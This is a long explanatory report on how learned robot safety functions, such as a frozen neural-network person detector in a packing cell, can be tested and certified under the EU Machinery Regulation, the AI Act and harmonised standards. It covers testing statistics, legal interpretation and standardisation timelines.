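A manufacturer can specify where a learned motion policy may move the arm and how fast, but the conventional safety layer already enforces those limits. It is much harder to define what counts as putting a part down where it won't fall on someone later. A proof about the policy is therefore easiest to state for the hazards that the safety layer already controls, where the proof is least needed.

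### Confidence from process and earlier evidence

Supporters of certification reply that assessors accept ordinary safety software because of how it was developed, without waiting for millions of hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, consider that practice poorly founded too. They found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following its recommended practices proves about a system's reliability. The standard also recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard's writers recognise how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

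Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that good practice is evidence that a program has no faults, but only indirect evidence of a particular failure rate. This weakens the comparison between ordinary software and a neural network. A short program that stops a robot arm may well be free of faults, in which case its design will never cause a failure. No one expects a neural network to detect every person in its camera images, so its developer has to show how often it misses someone.

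The Machinery Regulation does not require statistical proof of a failure rate, so a notified body may legally give weight to a careful process. But if it accepts level d for the camera because of the process alone, it relies on a connection between process and miss rate that nobody has measured.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a more rigorous way to use earlier evidence. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities after the test, but few assessors can justify such a detailed starting point. With the conservative method, they state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a certain goal. They then calculate the result for the least favourable starting point consistent with that statement.

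*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. By the usual calculation, it takes 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

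If the test produces no failures, their result simplifies to approximately

t = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

where θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, p is the rate that the test has to rule out, and c is the confidence required at the end. For level d, p is one failure per million hours. If ε is one per ten million hours and c is 95%, an assessor with 90% initial confidence needs about 830,000 hours instead of 3 million. With 10% initial confidence, the figure is 5.7 million.

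The 90% is hard to justify. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its previous projects. If nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes to reach 90%. In this example, a success is a detector that fails no more than once in ten million hours, and confirming even one success by testing takes about 30 million hours. A company selling its second camera network can't make that argument, though a manufacturer of conventional equipment with decades of accident records might.

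If the assessor's initial confidence concerns a rate of one failure per ten million hours, no amount of testing under this method can justify a claim of one per twenty million. A single failure during the test also greatly increases the testing required. If the best rate any such detector could achieve is one failure per billion hours, one missed person would raise the requirement from 830,000 hours to about 7.7 million. This is because the least favourable assumption is that good detectors are almost perfect, and so would hardly ever have missed anyone.

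Earlier testing can count towards a new version, but its value is limited by the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. In the self-driving example, suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident. The new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

The records also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a classifier that decides when to override a self-driving car. It found that records which don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A log for the packing cell would therefore have to list missed people separately from coats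 mistaken for people.

### Simulated approaches

Simulation can shorten testing. If a computer can generate and check one approach a second, 100 computers can get through the 5.6 million approaches that the camera needs in about 16 hours. But as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, cheap computing power shifts the doubt to whether the test software works properly and judges the results correctly.

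With a camera, the assessor must also judge whether the simulated images are realistic enough. Suppose the simulator leaves out conditions that occur in one real approach in 10,000, such as steam in front of the lens, and the network misses half of the people in those conditions. It then misses at least one real approach in 20,000, almost a hundred times the permitted rate, even if it detected every person in a billion simulated approaches.

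In their 2025 paper on scenario testing, Zhao and colleagues found no rigorous way to measure a simulation's fidelity and convert it into a level of risk. They proposed their own measure, but only as a first step. They also warned against treating a long list of difficult scenarios as proof. A developer can work through the list without learning how likely an accident is, and may spend much of the effort on faults that would appear once in 5,000 years.

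Knowing how often each situation occurs helps. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each situation and updating it as evidence accumulates. The packing cell's manufacturer could then test the network heavily on crouching workers and weight the results by how often workers crouch. But if 99 approaches in 100 are by people walking upright, the network can miss only about one in 1.9 million of those, and showing that still takes millions of approaches.

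Simulation is much better for exposing a bad detector than for proving that a detector is good. If the network misses a worker in a realistic simulated image, the manufacturer knows after a single run that the detector can fail.

### Redundancy and a lower target

The most promising reply is to require less of each learned part, for example by giving the packing cell two independent detectors. Butler and Finelli object that no feasible amount of testing can establish such independence.

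Suppose each detector misses one approach in 5,000, which is better than the required one in 1,400. If their misses are independent, both miss the same approach once in 25 million. But if the detectors share one in ten of their misses, both miss the same approach once in 50,000, which is 38 times the permitted rate. A test of 4,200 approaches would still have about a 92% chance of showing no shared miss. To show that shared misses stay within the permitted rate, the manufacturer would need the same millions of approaches as for a single detector.

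Shared failures are common in practice. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. For instance, a worker half hidden in shadow is hard to detect with any ordinary camera.

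Redundancy works better if a conventional sensor provides most of the protection. Suppose the packing cell's scanner has the larger boundary, so that the camera is needed only for someone who climbs onto a pallet above the beam. If that happens once in 1,000 hours, the camera may miss one climber in 2,500 without exceeding its share of 0.4 dangerous failures per million hours. The manufacturer then needs about 7,500 trials without a miss, by the zero-failure formula, which is feasible with volunteers.

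The objection to certifying learned software is much weaker for a design like this, although it does not disappear. The trials have to include people climbing, leaning and reaching, because the network may handle these unusual postures worst. The manufacturer also has to know how often people climb. If someone starts leaving a pallet next to the bin and workers step onto it once a day, dangerous misses will be about 40 times as frequent as the calculation allowed, even though the camera and its network have not changed.

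## Whether a model that no longer learns must go to a notified body

A notified body assesses the evidence for the packing cell's camera system only if someone has to submit it. That depends on whether the system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", a phrase that the Machinery Regulation uses in items 5 and 6 of Annex I, Part A, but does not define. The camera's network is frozen, so it will process the same image in the same way for as long as the cell runs.

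On a broad reading, the two items cover the camera because training makes its behaviour self-evolving. A narrow reading limits them to systems that keep changing in use.

The choice also affects which rules apply from August 2028. The requirements on data and human oversight that the Commission must add to Annex III will apply only to AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. According to a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a component is high-risk under that article if it is a safety component and the product requires third-party assessment. Those requirements would therefore probably not apply to a frozen network that does not have to go to a notified body.

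### The case for covering frozen models

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, which it calls "capability-based". Under this reading, the test is whether a system behaves adaptively because of what it has learned, regardless of when the learning took place. This would cover pre-trained networks that classify images and policies that developers freeze after reinforcement learning. One of Intertek's examples is a network that monitors factory equipment for anomalies. Its parameters are fixed, but it responds to patterns that are new to it, which Intertek regards as a form of evolved behaviour.

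By the same reasoning as in that example, the packing cell's laser scanner would be self-evolving, because it also responds to shapes that nobody tested it on, yet no one calls it that. "Self-evolving" suggests a process that is still going on, whereas "evolved" describes a finished one. Intertek mentions "expert interpretations" but names no expert and cites no provision, and it sells assessments of both machinery and AI.

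A better argument is in recital 54 of the Machinery Regulation, where the European Union's legislators explained why they wanted a third party to assess these systems. They listed "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", but not continued change. A frozen camera network depends on its data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. Freezing the parameters also doesn't protect a worker who crouches behind a tray in a posture missing from the training images.

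The narrow reading would also mean that the two items cover almost no products. According to Intertek, only a small subset of AI applications update their parameters in operation. Few of those are likely to perform safety functions, because Annex III forbids potentially hazardous changes during a learning phase, and the technical report TR 5469 allows continued learning only where the AI cannot affect a safety function. Legislators would have made a procedure compulsory for products that could hardly ever pass it. They may have wanted this as a precaution against a rare and dangerous design, but the reasons in recital 54 are much more general.

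### The case for leaving them out

The narrow reading gives the words their ordinary meaning. On this reading, nothing in the cell evolves by itself, because a training program adjusted the camera's network on the developer's computers before there was a product to sell.

If training were enough to make a system "self-evolving", the term would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches", since all machine-learning systems have been trained. *Control systems in the new regulation*, a chapter in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties of the products that need certification. The word "partially" also fits the narrow reading. It would describe a camera system in which most of the network is fixed but the last layer keeps adjusting to the light in the factory.

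Annex III uses a very similar phrase for hazards that might arise after sale from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. A frozen network has no such evolution. Recital 32 covers planned software updates in a separate sentence, which suggests that a new version sent out by the manufacturer doesn't count as evolution either.

Supporters of the broad reading can answer that the phrase in Annex III is slightly different and need not mean the same as the one in Annex I, because it refers to "behaviour or logic" and to machines that work with varying levels of autonomy. IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, takes the Annex III wording to be the Regulation's definition of AI. If that is right, the wording should cover frozen models, because an AI system under the AI Act "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but does not have to (Springlex, *Article 3 Definitions*).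 The comparison with the AI Act can also support the narrow reading, since the Machinery Regulation makes self-evolving behaviour a condition rather than an option. Neither inference is strong, because the AI Act became law a year after the Machinery Regulation.

Many summaries do not address the question. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), for example, lists the two items under "AI-related machinery" without interpreting them.

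Recital 55 does not settle the matter. It excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The installed camera network can no longer learn, so it fits the first half of that description. But no one programmed its way of recognising people, so it fits the second half badly, and the "and" implies that software must meet both halves to be excluded. The recital's other sentence limits the procedures to self-evolving systems, but that phrase is undefined. A frozen network therefore fits neither description clearly, and recitals are only an aid to interpretation.

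### How "AI" became "self-evolving behaviour"

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) used a broader term for the new type of high-risk product, "machinery with AI ensuring safety functions", which would almost certainly have included a frozen person detector. By June 2023 the legislators had replaced "AI" in the list with the present phrase. A defender of the narrow reading can argue that they had a wide term available and chose a narrower one.

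They may also have had a more mundane reason. The AI Act was still under negotiation, so a machinery law that relied on the term "AI system" would have depended on a definition that didn't yet exist. The compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which governments endorsed that January, is consistent with this explanation. It dropped a passage that had left the risks of AI systems to the future AI Act, and it removed the references to AI systems from the recital on risk assessment. That recital kept the duty to consider an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. In the 2021 version the duty applied only to machinery that integrated an AI system, so removing the references broadened the recital to cover any machinery.

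The drafting history favours the narrow reading of "evolving". In 2021 the European Commission wrote that manufacturers would have to assess risks appearing after sale because of a machine's "evolving and autonomous behaviour", so the word referred to change after sale from the start of the drafting.

The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, although the broad reading is closer to its purpose. EU courts consider both wording and purpose, so a manufacturer would be rash to assume that either reading will prevail.

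### When a system ensures a safety function

Even on the broad reading, a learned system needs a notified body only if it ensures a safety function. The two laws define the related term "safety component" differently, so it is easy to apply the wrong test.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that its maker designs or intends for a safety function and sells separately. The definition also requires that the component's failure would endanger people and that the machine can work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. The packing cell's camera system meets these conditions if a supplier sells it for protecting people, because the arm could pack parts without it. A camera system that the cell's manufacturer builds in-house doesn't meet them, which is why item 6 exists.

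Under the AI Act's definition, which the European Union revised in July 2026, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. A recital adds that a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience. That exclusion limits only the first condition, so a component with no safety purpose can still qualify if its failure is dangerous.

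The learned policy that moves the packing arm is there for automation, so it has no safety function. But a malfunction could endanger someone, for example if the arm dropped a heavy casting on a worker's hand. The policy could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2606300299*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for an extra sentence to match the AI Act's definition to the one for machinery, but the definitions still differ. The Machinery Regulation's definitions apply to items 5 and 6, and under them the manufacturer can assess the policy without a notified body.

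A manufacturer can't avoid the notified body just by describing a system as a convenience. In a brochure for the packing cell, it could fairly describe the camera as a way to reduce scanner stops if the scanner has the larger boundary. In the compact layout, the camera serves to fulfil a protective measure, however the manufacturer describes it.

The policy could also meet the same test. If the manufacturer trained it to keep the robot away from people and relied on that behaviour to justify a smaller boundary, the policy would ensure a safety function too. With a vision-language-action model, the notified body might then have to assess the entire model, because no separate part of it keeps the robot away from people.

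### Only the embedded system

For machinery under item 6, recommendation CNB/M/00.513 limits the notified body's assessment to the embedded systems rather than the complete machine. The recommendation comes from a working group on items 5 and 6 set up by the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. The limit follows from the words "in respect only of those systems" in the item itself, so the July 2026 change in the law leaves the recommendation intact, unlike its companion CNB/M/00.514.

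The sheet does not define where an embedded system ends. In the packing cell, the system could be the network alone, or it could also include the lens, the computer and the circuit that limits the arm's speed. A body that examined only the network could not confirm performance level d, so it would make more sense to include everything from the lens to that circuit. The body would also need the arm's stopping times and the number of approaches per shift, so it would have to understand a good deal about a cell it does not certify.

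The boundary is harder to draw if a single network finds both the parts in the bin and the people around it. Retraining it to recognise a new casting might change how well it detects a crouching worker. The manufacturer could try to show that the two tasks don't affect each other, but using two networks would be easier.

If the manufacturer buys a camera system that a third party has already assessed, it does not have to repeat the assessment for the cell merely because the cell contains the camera. Recital 54 makes this explicit.

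### The packing cell under each reading

The table assumes the compact layout, in which the scanner's boundary allows only for a slow arm. It also assumes that the policy plays no part in protecting people.

| Part of the cell | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Its maker, if it follows suitable harmonised standards in full | The same |
| Frozen camera system, sold separately | Notified body, under item 5 | Notified body, unless suitable harmonised standards cover it in full |
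| Frozen camera system, built by the cell's manufacturer | Notified body, under item 6 | Manufacturer |
| Camera system that keeps learning in the cell | Notified body, under item 5 or 6 | The same |
| Packing policy, frozen or still learning | Manufacturer | The same |

Even under the narrow reading, the supplier of a camera system sold separately may need a notified body. Because the system detects people, it would fall under Part B, like the scanner. Harmonised standards would let the supplier avoid a notified body, but they may not exist for neural networks.

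The narrow reading would mainly benefit a manufacturer that builds its own camera system. Robot cells are not on the list, so this manufacturer could assess a frozen network itself, without a notified body, while a specialist supplier with an identical network might have to use one. That difference is hard to defend as safety policy. EU legislators wrote in recital 54 that self-evolving systems should have third-party assessment whether a company sells them separately or builds them into a machine. If frozen models count as self-evolving, the same rule would apply to both companies.

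With the larger scanner boundary, the manufacturer itself could probably assess a built-in camera system on either reading. A system that its supplier sells for protecting people would still be a safety component, because the supplier's intention counts.

A camera system that retrains itself every night on images from the cell is the easiest variant to classify. It changes through its own operation, so it is self-evolving on both readings. A packing policy that learns in the same way doesn't need a notified body, but the manufacturer must apply the Annex III requirements for self-evolving control systems.

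Some designs are hard to classify even under the narrow reading. Suppose the manufacturer collects images from all its customers, retrains the network at its own premises and sends out a new version each month. The network is probably not self-evolving, because the manufacturer makes the changes. Or suppose the parameters never change, but the system keeps a record of what it has detected and stops slowing the arm for a figure that hasn't moved for an hour. This avoids needless slowing for a coat on a hook but endangers a worker who has collapsed. The system's behaviour depends on what it has recorded in the cell, although the model is frozen by the usual definition.

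### What would settle the dispute

The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation is the most likely source of an early answer. The expert group decided in April 2026 that the guide should focus on cybersecurity and AI, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. But in October the editorial group reported that its draft on AI safety functions still needed coordination and lacked full approval. On 5 November the expert group endorsed four other chapters, which the Commission released as a "Temporary and Partial Publication". One covers control systems, but only resistance to outside influences and the logging of software versions. As of 11 November, the Commission still planned to publish the guide in the fourth quarter of 2026.

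A chapter in the guide that adopted either reading would probably be enough for most manufacturers and notified bodies, even though the guide is not binding. The notified bodies could also agree on their own recommendation for use. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery has already produced two sheets on items 5 and 6, but neither explains what "self-evolving" means. A sheet that did would at least stop one body from turning away a frozen detector that another would insist on examining.

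The Commission could amend Annex I by delegated act to add safety components that rely on trained models, whether or not the models keep learning. Any member state can start the process by raising a concern about a category missing from the list, and the Commission must then assess the risk immediately. The Commission would have to consult experts and give companies enough time to adapt, so the change could not take effect by 20 January 2027. The separate delegated acts due by August 2028 can change only Annex III, and a definition placed there would not automatically apply to Annex I.

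Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the current wording. A case could begin if a national authority ordered a manufacturer to withdraw a cell because no notified body had examined its frozen camera network. If the manufacturer challenged the order, the national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice, which would probably take more than a year to answer.

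Until then, a manufacturer risks more by skipping a required assessment than by paying for an unnecessary one, which would lose it only the fee and some months. If it skips a required assessment, it puts the CE mark on a cell it is not entitled to sell, and may have to withdraw every unit.

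## What harmonised standards can and cannot establish

A manufacturer taking its camera system to a notified body would prefer to have followed a harmonised standard, because that leaves less for the two to dispute. Existing standards cover much of the packing cell, including how far people must stay from the arm, but none seems to cover how often a camera network may miss a person.

### How a standard acquires legal effect

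Under Article 20(1) of the Machinery Regulation, a product that follows only part of a harmonised standard is still presumed to conform to the requirements that part covers. A standard gives rise to this presumption only after a long process.

The European Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, which may decline it. If they accept, their technical committees write the standard, often jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. About half of the roughly 800 harmonised machinery standards are joint, according to the Commission's April 2026 minutes.

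Every harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which links its clauses to the legal requirements they cover and lists the relevant requirements they leave out. Committees tend to start from a machine's hazards and fill in this annex afterwards, as Italy remarked at the European Commission's April 2025 expert meeting. Under a new template, they will have to list every Annex III requirement in it. Readers should then be able to see at once if a robot standard does not cover self-evolving behaviour.

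Consultants working for the Commission then compare the standard with the law, which takes about seven months, according to IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal*. If the Commission accepts the standard, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, which removes the presumption for some requirements. When Germany asked it to delete EN 50434, a standard on garden shredders, from the list, the Commission kept the standard but added a restriction about objects that the machine throws out. A restriction can name specific requirements, as one on Great Britain's separate list does. Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026), a manufacturer that follows EN 1829-1:2021, on high-pressure water jet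 machines, gets no presumption for several requirements, including section 1.2.1 on control systems. The Commission could restrict a robot standard in the same way if the standard covered everything except learned control.

Despite the presumption of conformity, a national authority can still show that a machine is dangerous, and a member state can object to the standard itself, but objections take time. The Commission notified Germany's objection in September 2023 and published the restriction in early 2026, so manufacturers could rely for more than two years on a standard that the Commission eventually found incomplete. France has objected to the standard on ride-on lawnmowers, citing rollover accidents, and the expert group left the matter open in April 2026. A mistake in a standard for person detectors could go uncorrected for at least as long, because authorities have hardly any accident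 data on these detectors.

### A standard never replaces the notified body in Part A

The maker of the laser scanner, a Part B product, may not need a notified body if it follows suitable standards in full. A self-evolving camera system is in Part A, so its maker needs a notified body even if it follows such standards. A standard would make the camera's assessment cheaper and more predictable, because the maker and the notified body would know in advance which tests count, but the notified body would still examine the system and could refuse the certificate.

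The Machinery Regulation is stricter than the AI Act about when a product must go to a notified body. The European Union's legislators explained in July 2026 that the AI Act does not automatically require a notified body for a product with high-risk AI. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer use harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer keeps that option.

When standards are late, more Part B products need a notified body. EUnited, an association of engineering companies, asked in April 2025 whether manufacturers would be exempt if the delay was not their fault. The European Commission replied that an exemption would not be legally possible.

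The delay could affect even the scanner, which has no learned part. The Machinery Regulation adds requirements to protect safety software from corruption, and Part B products with digital elements may need a notified body if no suitable standard covers them. CEN and CENELEC planned to publish such a standard, EN 50742, in October 2026 and hoped for a citation before January 2027. If the citation comes later, notified bodies may have to assess conventional scanners at the same time as their first learned detectors.

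### What the Commission has asked for

The European Commission adopted its request for standards under the Machinery Regulation, known as M/605, on 20 January 2025. The *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list new and revised standards on machines with self-evolving behaviour and on safety functions that use machine learning. A separate entry on robotics includes learned safety functions. The deadline was 20 January 2026 for priority standards and is 20 January 2034 for later work.

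In April 2025, the CEN and CENELEC representative told the expert group that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. No machinery standard for learned safety functions seems to have been ready by the first deadline.

M/605 also limits what such a standard could contain. A committee may not define legally relevant terms that the Machinery Regulation leaves undefined, so it cannot decide what "self-evolving behaviour" means. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) treated high-risk AI in machinery and self-evolving safety systems as the same thing. This fits the view that frozen models need a notified body, but the Commission had not endorsed that draft.

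A standard under M/605 must include ways to assess whether a product complies. It may not make compliance depend on how a company is managed or how qualified its staff are. A committee could therefore require a camera system to pass a detection test, but it could not accept good management of the development department in place of that test.

Standards must also protect people of different ages, sizes and postures, on the basis of recent data about the EU's population. This requirement could be very useful for testing person detectors, because a committee could specify which bodies and postures a test must include. However, a study for the European Commission screened about 300 standards and found that most did not use up-to-date body measurements.

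The 2024 draft would have required machinery standards to be "based on" those written for the AI Act. The adopted request only requires committees to take those standards into account, which leaves robot specialists free to set limits that a general AI standard lacks.

The Commission may replace the AI part of M/605. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission is expected to make a separate request for standards on AI-enabled machinery, to accompany the requirements due by August 2028. The AI Act standards it requested in 2023 were still overdue three years later. At that pace, machinery standards requested in 2027 would be ready in 2030 or later.

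### The first list under the Machinery Regulation

For conventional machinery, most of the work is carrying over standards from the old Machinery Directive. By April 2026, the Commission had almost finished reviewing about 670 of them with the standards organisations and its consultants. It planned to add restrictions where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as those on AI.

The standards organisations and the consultants sometimes disagreed about how much a standard covered. Some participants at the April meeting suggested adopting the more restrictive view in such cases to finish the list sooner. But manufacturers would then get no presumption of conformity for some requirements that their standards may cover.

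The Commission described the first list under the Machinery Regulation as a priority but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

The packing cell's speed and distance limits come from the robot standard ISO 10218:2025. The Commission cited both parts of the standard under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, which mentions no restriction. But the Directive ends on 20 January 2027, and the standard needs a citation under the Regulation for cells sold after that.

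When the Commission cites ISO 10218 again, it will probably exclude the requirements on self-evolving control. The presumption of conformity should still cover stopping distances, so a manufacturer that relies only on the scanner would be little affected. One that relies on the camera would have to show by other means that the camera detects people reliably enough.

If the list is not out by 20 January, the cell's manufacturer can still follow ISO 10218 and explain in its technical documentation how this meets the law. Without a cited standard, however, the scanner's maker would need a notified body.

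### How a copyright case held up the robot standard

ISO published the new robot standard in February 2025, but the Commission did not cite it until September 2026. The main cause of the delay was case C-588/21 P. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour, holding that a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it.

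CEN and CENELEC then stopped offering standards for citation. They resumed in October 2024, but only with standards developed in Europe. ISO and IEC went to court, arguing that releasing standards based on their work infringed their copyright. ISO and the Commission settled in October 2025, and CEN started sending ISO-based standards to the Commission again.

Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, told IBF Solutions that ISO 10218 had received a positive assessment in 2024, but only after much effort. So robot makers waited about a year and a half for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

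The case did not delay a standard for learned safety functions, because none was ready. But robotics committees work largely through ISO, so a future standard for learned detectors will probably need the same cooperation between ISO and the Commission. As a result of the ruling, anyone can now read a number of harmonised standards online for free, so a worker at the packing cell may be able to check the rules its manufacturer claims to have followed.

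The Commission has since proposed to speed up the system and give smaller companies more say in it, according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so it will not help anyone by January.

### Borrowing standards from the AI Act

The AI Act has its own standards programme. CEN and CENELEC accepted the European Commission's 2023 request for the standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting them. The committee released its first draft for public comment, prEN 18286 on quality management, in October 2025.

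In July 2026, EU legislators cited the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about the drafting of these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The legislators also added Article 20(10) to the Machinery Regulation as a stopgap. Under it, a high-risk system that complies with the relevant standards cited under the AI Act is presumed to meet the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This applies until the Commission has cited machinery standards for high-risk AI or adopted common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself.

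Annex III will have no requirements under that name until the Commission adds them by delegated act. On one reading, the presumption cannot apply before then. A recital to the European Union's July 2026 regulation supports this reading, because it introduces the stopgap directly after the delegated acts and gives the same reasons for both.

On another reading, the presumption can already attach to the existing requirements on self-evolving control, since the legislators did not give Article 20(10) a later starting date. A cited AI Act standard on record-keeping could then help to show that the camera system logs its decisions properly, but such standards would help only where the two laws overlap. The AI Act has no requirement about keeping a robot within its movement space, so a standard written for that Act is unlikely to deal with it. The recital also limits the stopgap to standards that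 "cover the relevant essential requirements", so a standard on documentation can't create a presumption that the arm stops in time.

It is also unclear when the stopgap ends. Under a literal reading of the text, it would end for all machinery as soon as the Commission cited any machinery standard on high-risk AI, even one that applied only to lawnmowers. It would make more sense for an AI Act standard to lose its effect only where a machinery standard replaces it.

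After August 2028, Article 20(10) could matter most for quality management. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's article on that subject, but under M/605, machinery standards may not depend on management systems. A cited AI Act standard could fill that gap. It would give the camera's manufacturer a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for how often the camera fails to detect a person.

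### Assessing a product without a standard

Until suitable standards exist, the notified body has to assess each Annex III requirement separately, relying on cited standards where they apply and judging the manufacturer's own solutions elsewhere. The table shows how this applies to the compact packing cell.

| Question | Most relevant standard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the arm stop in time once the system has detected someone? | ISO 10218-2:2025 | Cited under the old Directive |
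| Can someone tamper with the safety software? | EN 50742 | Publication planned for October 2026 |
| Did the developer manage its data and records properly? | AI Act standards from JTC 21 | Late |
| How often may the camera miss someone? | None known | No request specifically for such a limit |

The notified body needs another benchmark for the last question. It could compare the camera with the larger scanner boundary and ask the manufacturer to justify any extra risk to workers.

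The notified body can also consult documents that the Commission has not cited, such as TR 5469 or a draft of TS 22440. These create no presumption of conformity, but the manufacturer has to take account of the state of the art in any case. IBF Solutions argues that companies often overestimate the legal effect of the presumption, and that a newer standard may be closer to the state of the art than a cited one. Consulting newer documents makes sense for a learned detector, provided the notified body judges each on its merits. Following TR 5469 shows that the developer considered sensible questions, but the body still has to decide whether the developer's answers are good enough.

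Two competent notified bodies could reach different decisions about the same camera, because one might accept 7,500 trials without a miss while the other might ask for millions. A standard that set a common limit would be valuable for that reason alone, even if the limit were somewhat arbitrary.

### Whether standards can supply the missing limit

People who expect standards to close the gap can point to robots that touch people. "Safe contact" once seemed as vague as "reliable detection" does now. In 2016, ISO set limits on force and pressure in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and ten years later the Commission cited them as part of ISO 10218-2. Assessors can therefore measure a collision and compare the result with those limits.

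A committee could do something similar for person detectors by specifying postures, clothing, light levels and partly hidden bodies, then setting a minimum number of trials and a maximum number of misses. It could also make detection easier. At the April 2025 meeting, ETUI, the European trade unions' research institute, mentioned machines whose operators had to wear special "detectable" clothing. If everyone at the packing cell wore a reflective vest, the network would detect them much more easily, but it might then miss a visitor without one.

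The limit would have to depend on the design of the cell. A few thousand trials can support the rate needed for a camera that only backs up the scanner, but not the rate needed in the compact layout. A committee could therefore permit learned detectors only alongside a conventional sensor that provides most of the protection. This rule would be easier to agree on than a test with millions of approaches.

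The standards now in preparation will probably establish less. The AI Act applies to software that sorts job applications as well as to products with safety functions, so a general standard for it can't specify how many crouching workers a camera may miss. It can require the developer to set a target, document the data and test the result. A notified body could then confirm that the developer had done all this without knowing whether the target was strict enough.

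Even a detailed test would prove less about a neural network than about a laser scanner. An engineer can test a scanner with a small object that reflects little light. If the scanner detects it, there is good physical reason to expect it to detect a larger, more reflective leg at the same distance. Nobody knows the equivalent worst case for a neural network, which might detect a small person in poor light and miss a tall one in a patterned jacket. Once a test is public, developers can also train their networks on similar images, which improves the score more than it improves detection in a real factory.

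Committees can also standardise only what their members agree on. M/605 requires standards to reflect the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and specialists still disagree about what evidence a learned safety function needs. An international committee may also agree on something that conflicts with EU law. France warned in April 2026 that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, would allow alternatives to physical guards where guards are impractical, although the Machinery Regulation requires guards for certain hazards. The Commission might have to restrict such a standard or refuse to cite it.

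A useful standard with a pass mark for the packing cell's camera is possible within several years, most likely for designs that rely mainly on a conventional sensor. A pass mark for the learned policy is much less likely, because a committee would first have to define which ways of packing a casting are safe.

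## What third-party tests show and who is competent to run them

As long as no standard sets a pass mark, a notified body has to judge the packing cell's camera system largely from test results. The value of those results depends on who ran the tests, how they chose the cases, and whether the developer knew the cases beforehand.

### What the technical file can contain

The manufacturer's own results will usually fill most of the file, because only the manufacturer has had the system for months. They are most useful for finding weak points. If the records show that earlier versions missed people in dark jackets, the assessor knows to test that first. The results are less convincing as proof of a low miss rate, since the company chose the cases and wants the certificate.

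An outside laboratory has less at stake than the manufacturer, although the manufacturer still pays it and may decide what it tests. Many laboratories are accredited, which means a national body has checked that they can carry out particular tests. A laboratory accredited to measure stopping times may not be accredited to count the people a robot fails to detect.

The notified body can also watch the manufacturer's tests or run its own. DGUV Test, which belongs to Germany's statutory accident insurers, usually tests on the manufacturer's premises, according to its *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026). An assessor who watches the tests can confirm that the manufacturer followed the procedure in its report. Running new cases is more useful because it shows how the system handles situations the developer didn't prepare for.

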